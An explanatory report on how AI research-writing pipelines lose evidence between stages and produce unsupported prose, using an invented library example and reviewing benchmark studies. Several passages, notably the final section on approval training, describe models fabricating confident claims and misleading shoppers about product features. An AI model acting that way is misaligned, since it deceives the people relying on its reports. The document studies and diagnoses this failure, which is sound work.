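# Evidence-free elaboration in AI writing pipelines and how to catch it

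## How an AI pipeline gets from source notes to a published text

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Given only a question, it answers from those patterns. With retrieval, a search step finds relevant passages and places them in the model's input beside the question. A deep research agent plans its own searches, reads the results, keeps notes and writes a long cited report with little human help. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into four components: query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all offer deep research agents, and there are many open-source versions.

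The basic pipeline design is a few years old. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024) presented STORM, a system that simulated conversations between a writer who asked questions and an expert who answered them from online sources. It drew up an outline from those conversations and the model's own knowledge, then expanded the outline into an article. Later systems rearrange or repeat these steps, but each step still works from what the previous one passed on, which is usually less than the previous one had. Evidence-free elaboration starts with this lost information, when a drafting model fills a gap in its notes with unsupported prose in the same voice as the rest.

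### An invented example

The following case is invented, including every detail in it. A publisher runs a pipeline to report on a city library's trial of night opening. Searching and note-taking leave it with six notes:

1. Start date: the trial began on 3 March (council notice).
2. Hours: participating branches stay open until midnight from Monday to Thursday (library website).
3. Branches: Central and Riverside take part (library website).
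4. Cost: the council set aside £240,000 for staff and security (council budget).
5. Opinion: a librarian says, "A city this size ought to have somewhere quiet to sit at ten at night" (library newsletter).
6. Objection: a residents' group near Riverside complained about late noise (local newspaper).

The notes contain nothing about visitor numbers, loans, who came in the evenings or what they got out of it. The outline still has an "Impact" section, and in the draft that section contains the claim that the longer hours "have helped make the library more accessible to residents with varied schedules".

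The table sets out a typical sequence of stages. Real systems merge some of them and loop back through others.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on | Leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline | The request, sometimes a preliminary search | A list of sections or sub-questions | Other possible structures, most of the exchange with the user |
| Search | Sections or sub-questions | A selection of pages | Rejected pages, many of them unread |
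| Note-taking | The text of the selected pages | Short extracts or summaries with source addresses | The rest of each page |
| Drafting | The outline and the notes | Continuous prose | Unused notes, often the exact words of the sources |
| Editing | The draft, sometimes the notes | Revised prose | Repetitions and awkward passages |
| Publication | The edited text | The text and its citations | The plan, the notes and the search history |

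### Outline and search

Some pipelines fix the outline before looking at any sources. In the planner, researcher and writer system of *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026), the planner outlines every section before the researcher gathers material for each. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *WebWeaver*, object that such an outline relies on what the model already knows, which may be out of date. They also object to searching first, because an undirected initial search then limits the report. In their own system, the planner searches, revises the outline, attaches to each section the identifiers of its evidence, and searches again. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a compromise in which several planners read sources before settling the plan, but the plan then stays fixed while other agents research the sections.

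The difference matters when a section turns out to have no evidence to support it. A planner that can still revise the outline can narrow the section or drop it. If the outline is fixed, the heading stays and the drafting model has to put something under it. *SurveyWeave* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier programs for writing literature surveys because they ran each stage once, so mistakes in retrieval or organization carried through to the end.

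A planner that had read no sources would probably still include an "Impact" section in the library report, since reports on trials tend to have one and readers want it. The heading is reasonable, but its presence in the plan is not evidence that anyone knows what the impact was.

Search then narrows the material. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an open-source assistant that a research group can run on its own machines. In Munin's deep research mode, the system retrieves roughly 100 candidate papers, a model screens their abstracts in a batch, and 25 to 30 papers are selected for full reading. Keeping a useless paper wastes only one reading, but if the screener discards a useful one, the user cannot tell from the finished document whether the answer was screened out or was never in the collection. Munin's developers therefore tuned the screener to keep papers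 when in doubt, and it logs each rejection with a reason.

This is the first point where the library pipeline could have detected its gap. A query about evening visitor numbers returns nothing, either because nobody has published any or because the screener discarded the relevant page. Munin can record this outcome because its plan marks every sub-question as open, resolved or unresolvable, and it can report the unresolved ones to the user. In LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025), a supervising agent compares the findings with the original brief and can order more searches for missing information. Both systems depend on a model correctly judging that a question remains unanswered. If a supervisor accepted the librarian's remark as evidence of impact, it would close the question without searching further.

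### From pages to notes

Notes take different forms in different pipelines. Li and colleagues' system produces a summary of each page for the planner and a set of extracts, such as quotations and figures, that it stores for drafting. Munin uses a form with fixed fields for the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference and the sub-question it answers. In *Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for business reports, a note consists of a short evidence statement, its source and the outline section it belongs to. Other designs keep less of the original wording. The search step in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (2025) returns a summarized answer, and each of LangChain's research agents writes a detailed answer to its own sub-question before passing it on.

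Fischer and colleagues say that detail can drop out when quotations are turned into notes, notes into sections, and sections into the finished document, so they have the drafting model work from the original quotations.

A subtler loss is that a record made up of a statement, a source and a section has no natural place for a search that found nothing. The six library notes would look the same whether the pipeline had searched hard for results and found none or had never searched for them. Cheng and colleagues deal with this outside the notes, by using the accumulated evidence to find gaps in each section of the outline and start new searches there.

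One reason not to give the drafting model the full sources is their size. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and developers pay by the token. Fischer and colleagues put a scientific paper at 15,000 to 35,000 tokens, so 25 papers come to between 375,000 and 875,000. LangChain reports that its agent kept hitting context window limits on long, raw search results until the developers trimmed them. Anthropic made the same point about its own Research feature, writing that "the essence of search is compression" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

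The other reason is accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also fabricated answers more often. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from about 42% to 54% on questions about things the documents did not contain. *ATLAS* (2026) tracked 26 models from 8,000 to a million tokens and found that performance declined fairly steadily up to 128,000, after which some models held up and others collapsed. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the drop may now be smaller, but they suggest that giving a model all the source material may not stop it from inventing text.

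Competing statements in the source material may cause more trouble than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) held length constant in five small open models and added statements that competed with the correct answer. A single rival statement multiplied the loss (the model's error measure) by between 9 and 110. It is not known whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger. If it does, there is still a reason to use notes, because a good set of extracts leaves out the material most likely to cause errors.

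AI pipelines usually condense the evidence into notes for a separate writer, but there are exceptions. In LongCat-DeepResearch, the agent that researches a section also writes it, directly from the evidence it gathered.

### Drafting

Some systems draft section by section. In Li and colleagues' system, the writer fetches the evidence that the outline lists for a section, writes the section, and clears that evidence from its context before starting the next. LangChain had agents write sections in parallel, but the reports were disjointed, so it now has one model write the whole report in a single pass from the brief and all the findings.

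Whether a system drafts section by section or in a single pass affects how visible the library gap is. A section-by-section system that looks up the notes for "Impact" gets an empty list, which a few lines of ordinary code could detect before any model starts writing. In a single pass, the same six notes are in the input for every heading, so no list is ever empty. The section-by-section check can also miss the gap if someone has filed the librarian's quotation under "Impact" for want of a better place. Munin does not let its drafting model add a section that has no sub-question behind it, but that rule only stops unplanned sections and would not stop "Impact", which was planned.

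Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, found a closely related failure in practice. They examined 100 runs from each of two research frameworks for what they call synthesis hallucination, in which the agent fills a required structure with content that its sources barely support or do not support at all. It appeared in 25 of the 100 runs from one framework and 80 of the 100 from the other. To identify it, they used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, with a rubric based on human reading of sample runs. The comparison between frameworks needs some care because they ran on different underlying models, and the judge, GPT-5, was also the model behind the framework with the lower count.

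### Claims, support and two meanings of hallucination

Evidence is checked claim by claim. A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own, and a sentence may contain several. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that splitting a sentence into claims has no natural end. Its example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", divides into one claim per state, and could be divided further until it yields "California exists". The library sentence contains at least two claims, that access improved and that the people who gained were those with varied schedules.

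A source supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim based on the source alone. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns a version of this idea into a two-stage procedure for human annotators, called Attributable to Identified Sources. Software can approximate the judgement with an entailment model, which classifies whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Fischer and colleagues use a similar model called MiniCheck, which has under a billion parameters and is small enough to run locally on every answer.

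Note 2 supports the library sentence as a claim about the timetable, because a building open until midnight is more accessible by definition. Under a heading about impact, though, "have helped" reads as a report of what happened to residents, and the opening hours alone don't show that.

People often call such text a hallucination, a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers also judged output against the source, so they counted a statement as a hallucination if the document did not support it, even if the statement was true. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. As models began answering questions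 without a document, the word came to cover false statements about the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate the conflict between these senses with a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked for his address, the model replies that he is fictional and has none, which is true but contradicts the passage.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reserves "factuality" for correctness about the world, which needs an outside check, and "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. By these definitions, the library sentence is an extrinsic hallucination, because the pipeline had no grounds for reporting that the trial helped shift workers. The trial may well have helped them, but nobody knows whether it did.

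### Editing and publication

Editing agents in these systems mostly work on the draft. In LongCat-DeepResearch, a global editor reads the assembled report, looks for repetition and conflicts between sections, and issues instructions. Local editors then revise their sections using facts and citations already in the text. An unsupported sentence therefore reaches them presented as fact, just as a supported one does. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) observes that reviewer agents also often work from the same evidence as the writer.

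Automatic checks at this stage tend to look for invented sources. Munin flags any web address or paper in an answer that no search returned, and any author's surname that appears in none of the results. The library sentence contains none of these, so it would pass. An editor with the six notes could catch it by looking for the note it came from, but without them would see only a mild, plausible sentence under a fitting heading.

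Publication usually removes the information needed to answer that question later. According to Rasheed and colleagues, existing logs record an agent's queries, the papers it retrieved and the code it ran, but do not link each claim to its evidence. Fischer and colleagues preserve a little more by recording for each citation whether the system read the full text, the abstract or a search snippet. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that audits the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. In the library case, the sentence has no citation to follow, and the published page does not show that the search for results found none.

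## Evidence-free elaboration and how it differs from other unsupported writing

The library report's sentence about "residents with varied schedules" is one instance of evidence-free elaboration. A passage counts as such when it meets three conditions:

1. The source notes are silent on the point.
2. The text asserts the point anyway.
3. Nothing tells the reader that the evidence is missing.

Read loosely, these conditions would either condemn a good deal of ordinary writing or let the library sentence through, so each needs spelling out.

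### What each condition requires

Notes are silent on a claim if nothing in them, alone or in combination, would give a careful reader reason to accept or reject it. Notes can mention a claim's topic and still be silent on the claim. The librarian's remark about somewhere quiet to sit at ten at night mentions the city and the late hour, so a search for related words might well return it, but it gives no reason to believe that anyone's access improved.

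Whether a claim lacks evidence also depends on which record a checker consults. Suppose the council notice had reported 4,000 evening visits in the first month, but the note-taking step had kept only the start date. If a drafting model then wrote "the trial has attracted thousands of evening visitors", it would be right by luck. A checker with only the notes would call the sentence unsupported, while a checker with the full notice would pass it. Under this definition the sentence is unsupported, because the notes were all the evidence the drafting model had. But an editor who suspects that note-taking lost something should reopen the notice before cutting the sentence.

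A writer can make a claim without stating it outright. The sentence "Building on the trial's popularity, the council will review the budget in autumn" presupposes that the trial is popular, though its main point is the budget review. The heading "A lifeline for night workers" implies that the trial has helped them. The question "Has the trial helped night workers?" doesn't claim that it has, and neither does a plan to find out.

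A notice counts as telling the reader only if it concerns the particular point and survives into the published text. A footer warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't count, because it applies equally to the start date and the impact and so doesn't help the reader tell them apart. A gap flag that the drafting model writes and an editor later removes doesn't count either.

A flag for missing evidence can itself make an unsupported claim. "The search found no visitor figures" reports something the pipeline has evidence for. "The council has not published any visitor figures" is a claim about the council, which an empty search result does not establish. "No problems have been reported at Central" is worse, because it presents a lack of notes as good news. Negative claims like the last two are also evidence-free elaboration, and readers can easily mistake them for candour.

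Evidence-free elaboration presents a claim as a finding when nobody in the pipeline had found it. The conditions do not depend on whether the claim is true or why the model wrote it.

### Generic wording

Most people who notice this kind of text notice its vagueness first. An easy test is to change the subject and see whether the sentence still works. The claim that longer hours "have helped make the museum more accessible to residents with varied schedules" would work just as well for a swimming pool.

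Evidence-free elaboration is usually vague, but the definition doesn't require it to be. If the drafting model had written "evening visits rose by 18% in the first month" when no note mentioned visits, the sentence would be specific and still meet all three conditions. It would also be more dangerous than a vague sentence in one way, because readers repeat figures.

Vagueness alone doesn't make writing evidence-free elaboration either. John Gallagher's essay *The orbital argumentation of AI writing* calls AI prose "orbital" because it circles a subject without touching it, and compares it to the work of someone who skimmed the reading and memorized a few important passages. One of his examples of this vagueness is the AI summary that mentions "insights" without saying what they are. To illustrate the problem, he asked GPT-5 in August 2025 for a map of Illinois with its cities labelled, and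 got a rectangle with the cities in more or less the right places. The fault is obvious in the map, but Gallagher thinks readers who skim will miss it in prose.

The essay records one reader's impressions, without counts, and describes how the text reads but doesn't establish what the model had to work from. A summary that mentions unnamed insights may come from a model that had the whole document. In that case the model failed to use its evidence, and the fix is to state the insights. If the notes are empty, there are no insights to state. The sentence can look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the notes.

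Gallagher also points out that people write this way. He remembers a college friend who combined passages from unread books with vague claims and usually got a good grade. He thinks orbital prose is good enough for meeting minutes and other records that nobody will read closely. That defence is reasonable for a document that only needs to exist, but it doesn't extend to a report someone will use to decide whether to renew the library trial.

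### Neighbouring failures

Several other faults leave a reader with unsupported or misleading text. They call for different repairs, so it helps to keep them separate.

| Failure | What the notes contain | What the text does | Library example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence-free elaboration | Nothing on the point | States it as fact | "The longer hours have helped residents with varied schedules" |
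| Invented reference | No such source | Cites it | A footnote to a council evaluation that does not exist |
| Unsupported citation | A real source about something else | Cites it for this claim | The impact sentence, with a link to the page of opening hours |
| Contradiction | One answer | Gives an incompatible one | "Branches stay open until 11 p.m." |
| Lost attribution | Somebody's opinion | States it as fact | "The trial has caused late noise near Riverside" |
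| Omission | A relevant fact | Leaves it out | No mention of the residents' complaint |
| Padding | Nothing further that is needed | Adds words but no claim | "We now turn to the opening hours" |

Invented references attract the most attention, partly because they are the easiest of these faults to prove. A cited publication either exists or doesn't, which is why Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) could audit 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. The library sentence couldn't be audited this way because there is no catalogue to check it against.

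Invented references are also becoming less common in the systems this report covers. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, regards them as a largely solved problem in research tools that retrieve their sources. Some of those that remain may not come from language models. Tay examines a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and cautions against assuming that a model made it up. Retrieval does much less to prevent elaboration. A tool that cites only pages it has opened can still write a sentence with no citation, or cite a real page for a claim the page doesn't make.

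That second possibility means a sentence can have two faults. If the library's opening-hours page is cited for the impact sentence, the sentence is both evidence-free elaboration and an unsupported citation. The link probably makes readers trust the sentence more, but it also makes the fault easier to catch because a checker can open the page.

Contradiction is what the previous section called an intrinsic hallucination. If the notes give the time as midnight and the text gives it as 11 p.m., a checker can compare the two and see the conflict. Elaboration has no corresponding note to compare, so a checker has to read all six notes and conclude that none of them bears on the claim. This takes longer and feels less certain than spotting a conflict.

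Lost attribution is the problem most similar to elaboration, and is easily confused with it. Note 6 records that a residents' group complained about late noise, which supports "residents complained about noise" but not "the trial has caused noise". An editor can fix the second sentence by attributing the claim to the residents. The impact sentence can't be fixed this way, because no one in the notes says that access improved.

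Omission is the opposite fault, in which the text leaves out something the notes contain. If the notes have an empty section on impact, a drafting model may drop that section without saying so. This avoids elaboration because the report makes no claims about impact, but it is still an omission because readers won't learn whether a search found no results or was never run.

Padding is the mildest fault on the list, but it is worth distinguishing from evidence-free elaboration because editors forgive padding. One way to test a sentence is to check whether deleting it removes a claim about the library. "We now turn to the opening hours" can be deleted without removing any. "The trial marks an important step for the city" resembles padding, but it claims that the trial matters, and nothing in the notes shows that it does.

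### Hard cases

Common knowledge doesn't need a citation, even when the drafting model adds it without a flag or any support in the notes. If the model writes, "Many people work during the day," nobody would want a source, and a rule that demanded one would make ordinary prose impossible. The exemption should cover only background facts that any reader would accept and that aren't about the particular subject. "Many people work during the day, so the longer hours have helped them" doesn't qualify, because the second half is a finding about this trial. "Libraries play a vital role in their communities" is harder to place, because many readers would accept it without question. But it is an evaluation that people do dispute, often when setting budgets, so an editor should treat it as a claim that needs support.

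Two notes can together support a claim that neither makes alone. Note 2 gives the hours at participating branches and note 3 lists Riverside as one of them, so together they establish that Riverside stays open until midnight on Tuesdays. This is why the first condition considers notes in combination. Other inferences look similar but aren't supported. The council set aside £240,000 and two branches take part, so the average is £120,000 a branch. It doesn't follow that each branch received £120,000, because the council may have split the money unevenly or kept some of it at the centre. An inference is supported if a careful reader with both notes would accept it without adding an assumption. Careful readers will sometimes disagree about that, and no definition will settle every case.

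A sentence can be true and still be evidence-free elaboration. Suppose the model correctly adds that the Riverside branch opened in 1974, a fact it learned from a local history site during training, but no note contains the date. An editor looking at the notes cannot distinguish a recalled fact from an invented one, and both may be written equally fluently. People use chatbots for what they learned in training, and a reply from memory comes with no promise of sources, but a publisher that presents a report as research has made that promise. In this case the fix is quick. If a search turns up a page confirming the opening date, adding a note gives the sentence support as written.

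**A hedged sentence** such as "The longer hours may have helped shift workers" makes a weaker claim than the confident version and is almost impossible to disprove. It still misleads, though less, because it doesn't tell the reader that evidence is missing. "May" usually suggests that some evidence exists and is inconclusive, and here there was none. A hedge can also hide who holds a view, as in "the trial is seen as a success". A writer who reasons openly states the gap and gives grounds the reader can judge, as in "The search found no data on who came, though a midnight closing time would suit people who finish work at nine".

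A **topic sentence** can be supported by the rest of its paragraph. No note calls the trial "small", but a paragraph can open with "The trial is small" if it goes on to say that two branches stay open late on four nights a week. "Reactions have been mixed" could just about introduce the librarian's remark and the residents' complaint, though there is only one of each, but "The trial has divided the city" would overstate them. An editor can check a topic sentence by reading the rest of the paragraph first and asking whether it would lead anyone to write that opening. A topic sentence with no supported sentences under it is an unsupported claim in a prominent place, which is common in "Impact" sections.

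Recalled facts are easy to classify under this definition, and hedges are fairly easy. Inference and common knowledge require more judgement, so anyone who counts instances of evidence-free elaboration needs to publish the rule they used for those two categories and, ideally, have a second person apply it.

### A test on 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, looked for unsupported text in a task similar to a reporter's work. They collected 300 documents about the litigation and policy debate over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five prompts, ranging from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a narrow request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with page numbers for the testimony.

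The researchers ran these prompts on three tools in July and August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the documents directly in its context window, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Google's NotebookLM searched the documents for relevant passages, and NotebookLM also cited them. Each tool answered every prompt with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the three authors checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence, recording the type of each hallucination and grading it as mild, moderate or alarming.

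Twelve of the 40 responses contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The researchers used a borrowed list of error types, such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, but almost everything they found fell under "miscellaneous". They saw two main patterns in that category.

The tools made confident remarks about the documents themselves, for example that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners", when nothing in the text said so. They also presented opinions as facts, as when a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" but didn't say who held the view. The more serious errors included ChatGPT's description of a possible ban as a reciprocal response to Chinese policy, an idea that appeared nowhere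 in the document it cited.

Only the remarks about audience and purpose are evidence-free elaboration. When a tool turns a senator's opinion into a fact, the documents do contain the claim, but the tool has dropped its attribution. Some remarks about audience and purpose are also borderline, since a careful reader might infer from a court filing's form that lawyers are its audience. Hagar and colleagues do not count the two patterns separately, so their 30% is not a rate for evidence-free elaboration. It does show that plausible interpretation was a larger problem than invented names or figures. They advise journalists that names and facts are probably right but that "the connective tissue of interpretation, characterization, and attribution requires scrutiny".

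They put this too strongly in their conclusion, where they write that models don't invent facts. Their own results include several fabricated quotations.

The study has clear limits. A single annotator made every judgement, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed, especially on the borderline cases. All the documents concern one topic, and each combination of tool, prompt and document set produced just one response. The researchers credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its retrieval and citations, but they say the study cannot separate the effects of how the three tools handle documents from those of their different underlying models. They describe the findings as directional. The tested versions are also more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

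The response counts also conflict. The methods section gives 10 responses for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, and the results section reverses them. Both versions fit the 40% rates, as 4 of 10 and 6 of 15, but the other figures favour the methods section. Faulty responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. With six faulty responses from Gemini, two from NotebookLM and four from ChatGPT, the total is 24 + 6 + 6 = 36 hallucinations. The researchers graded 5 as alarming and reported this as 14%, which matches a total of 36. The counts in the results section give a total of 31, of which 5 would be 16%. If the total was 36, six Gemini responses contained two-thirds of all the hallucinations, which is a narrow base for conclusions about language models in general.

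### Shares of failures and shares of reports

Hagar and colleagues also write that 64% of the faulty responses introduced inaccuracies or tangents. But that figure is the sum of the moderate (50%) and alarming (14%) grades, which are shares of individual hallucinations, not of responses. A larger study of AI-written reports is easy to misread in the same way.

That study, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), comes from the AI Agent Team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO. The team built a benchmark called FINDER from an existing set of 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Seven specialists added requirements on length, scope and format to the tasks, and the benchmark includes 419 checklist items for grading the reports. The team then used about 1,000 reports from deep research agents to build DEFT, a taxonomy of how such agents fail.

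The team derived the categories from the reports rather than from a preset list. They used five language models from different companies to identify faults in the records of the agents' work, and merging the duplicates left 51 concepts. Over three rounds, human experts labelled samples of 24 or 54 records, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions until 14 failure modes remained. The team grouped these under reasoning, retrieval and generation. A further 36 records, from two agents not used to build the taxonomy, produced no new category.

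One of the 14 modes is "strategic content fabrication", in which agents "generate unsupported but seemingly professional content". This is close to evidence-free elaboration but broader, because it covers invented survey methods and made-up data tables as well as bland sentences about accessibility. The word "strategic" also suggests a purpose, which a record of an agent's output cannot establish.

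Over 39% of the failures occurred in generation, and the team singles out strategic content fabrication as a main contributor. Retrieval accounted for over 32%. These are shares of failures, so the proportion of reports with a generation error could be much higher or lower than 39%, depending on how many errors each report had.

The team's results make it possible to see the difference. For each group of failures, every system receives a score

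S = 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°),

where E is the number of errors over the 100 tasks. A system with no errors scores 100, and one with 100 errors scores 0. Working backwards from the published scores gives the error counts. Here they are for three of the systems, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini Deep Research and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot:

| System | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Generation errors | Generation as a share of the system's errors |
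| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 | 37% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 23 | 46 | 70 | 50% |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 | 59% |

The two OpenAI systems made almost the same number of generation errors, but these were 37% of o3's errors and 50% of the other system's, because o3 made many more errors of other kinds. If a developer improved o3's retrieval and changed nothing about its writing, generation errors would make up a larger share of its total.

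Kimi K2 made about half as many retrieval errors as o3 but more generation errors. This suggests that better searching alone would not stop agents from fabricating. The evidence is not conclusive, because it covers only three systems from 2025 and the generation errors include faults other than fabrication.

The counts by Yu and colleagues in the previous section are more useful for estimating how many reports are affected, because they are counts of runs. Their category, synthesis hallucination, is also closer to the library's "Impact" section. But it includes some text that has a little evidence behind it, so the counts may overstate how often a model writes without any evidence.

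## Why models write more than their notes contain

Evidence-free elaboration probably has several causes that act together. In experiments, models add claims even when a prompt lists everything they may use. Training on human approval can make a small model assert things it has no information about. One research agent's rate of unsupported claims doubled when it worked from unfiltered notes. Asking for longer text also lowers accuracy, although in the clearest experiment on length, the model wrote from memory rather than from notes. An outline may also push a model to invent text for an empty section, which fits how agents behave but is still an inference.

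### Adding to a complete list

A drafting model might add material because its notes are too thin. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) rules out that explanation with a task called Precise Information Control (PIC). The model receives an instruction, such as to write a biography, and a list of short claims that is sufficient to carry it out. In the full setting, the model must include every claim and add nothing. In the partial setting, it may leave claims out but still may not add any.

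To score an output, one model splits it into claims and another checks them against the list:

precision = output claims that match an input claim ÷ all output claims

recall = input claims that appear in the output ÷ all input claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Additions lower precision and omissions lower recall, so F1 reaches 100% only if the model makes neither mistake. Suppose each of the six library notes is one claim. A draft that includes all six and invents two about impact has a precision of 6/8, a recall of 6/6 and an F1 of 86%. A draft that includes five and adds nothing has a precision of 5/5, a recall of 5/6 and an F1 of 91%.

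The researchers adapted eight existing datasets into a benchmark, PIC-Bench. The table shows results for GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model they tested, measured by F1 in the full setting and precision in the partial setting.

| Task | Setting | Samples | Average claims supplied | GPT-4o score | Perfect outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntityBios (biographies) | Full | 183 | 50.5 | 91.9% | 7.7% |
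| PopBios-P (biographies of famous people) | Full | 111 | 20.1 | 94.0% | 27.0% |
| PopBios-CF (the same, with the person swapped) | Full | 111 | 20.1 | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| AskHistorians (history questions) | Full | 158 | 19.2 | 96.1% | 37.3% |
| ELI5 (simple explanations) | Full | 146 | 12.5 | 93.9% | 47.3% |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | Full | 152 | 13.5 | 92.7% | 47.4% |
| FACTS (answers from long documents) | Partial | 150 | 63.5 | 87.4% | 51.3% |
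| XSUM (news summaries) | Partial | 200 | 30.6 | 93.0% | 84.0% |

He and colleagues write that leading models hallucinate "in over 70% of outputs". The figure comes from the full setting, where on average 27.9% of GPT-4o's outputs had a perfect F1 and 72.1% did not. A single omission can prevent a perfect F1, so the figure doesn't measure how many outputs had something added. The partial setting is a better guide to additions. In that setting, 67.7% of GPT-4o's outputs had perfect precision, so about a third contained at least one claim that the checker could not match to the list. Even this may be too high, because the checker accepts a claim only if it means the same as one on the list. It would reject an inference that takes two notes to establish, such as that Riverside stays open until midnight on Tuesdays.

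The number of claims also matters. GPT-4o had almost the same F1 on EntityBios and ExpertQA, but six times as many perfect outputs on ExpertQA. Each EntityBios biography came with about 50 claims and each ExpertQA question with about 13, so the model had many more chances to make a mistake in a biography, and it has even more in a full-length research report.

The PopBios-CF task attaches claims about one famous person to another, so that Oscar Wilde becomes the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's F1 was about 19 points lower on these biographies than on the unswapped ones, which suggests that some errors arise because what a model learned in training competes with the information in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 1.0% on this task, but that was because it refused to write the false biographies. Leaving the task out raises Claude's average F1 in the full setting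 from 69.4% to 83.0%.

Stringing the input claims together earns a perfect score for obeying the constraint, but an evaluator model rated such text 2.01 out of 5 for following the instruction, against 3.75 for Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary answers. The hard part seems to be turning a list into connected prose. Larger models in the same family generally did better, and so did a small model that the researchers trained for the task. Reasoning before answering did not help much, since 32-billion-parameter reasoning models scored about the same as ordinary models a quarter of their size.

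These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when a driver changed tyres. Santillana gave the models timing data and instructed them to use nothing else. The data supported between 80% and 90% of their claims, depending on the model and language. The rest included claims that contradicted the data and claims the data could neither confirm nor refute, and only the second kind could be elaboration. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote open-ended recaps of whole races, the data supported only 49% of its claims.

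Santillana's checker checks only certain types of fact, such as pit laps, tyre types and finishing positions, so it can miss the sort of sentence that appeared in the library report. In one case, the data recorded that a driver had protected a teammate but didn't name the teammate. A model named him as Verstappen and wrote that the move had caused a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the explanation still got a perfect precision score.

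### Training on human approval

Developers commonly refine language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like a confident answer and can't check it, this process can reward the model for sounding confident without evidence.

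Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether it does. They take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth, and they look for four forms of it:

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent language that adds no substance, such as praise for a car's style and charm.
- **Paltering** uses true statements to mislead, for example by citing a fund's strong returns and leaving out its risks.
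- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say".
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

Unverified claims come closest to evidence-free elaboration. Weasel words resemble the hedged sentences discussed earlier. Paltering is a separate problem because it starts from facts the model has.

The most useful experiment used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios in which an AI assistant helps someone shop. The shopper wants a particular feature, such as 5G support, but sees only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each scenario. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature in one version and that it didn't in another, while in the third the entry was blank. The blank version closely matches source notes that don't cover a point.

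Before approval training, Llama-3-8b told the shopper that the product had the feature in 20.9% of the blank cases. After training, it did so in 84.5%, while the share of cases in which it said it didn't know fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. In the remaining cases it said that the product lacked the feature, which was also unsupported, so the total rate of unsupported answers rose from 37.7% to 90.3%. Even when the assistant's information showed that the feature was missing, its false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

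Liang and colleagues also asked whether training had confused the model or only changed what it was willing to say. They estimated its belief in a statement from the probability it gave to the answer in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between those probabilities and the model's explicit claims. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the estimates closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, and not more confused about it. If so, a model may have a better idea of what it doesn't know than its prose suggests.

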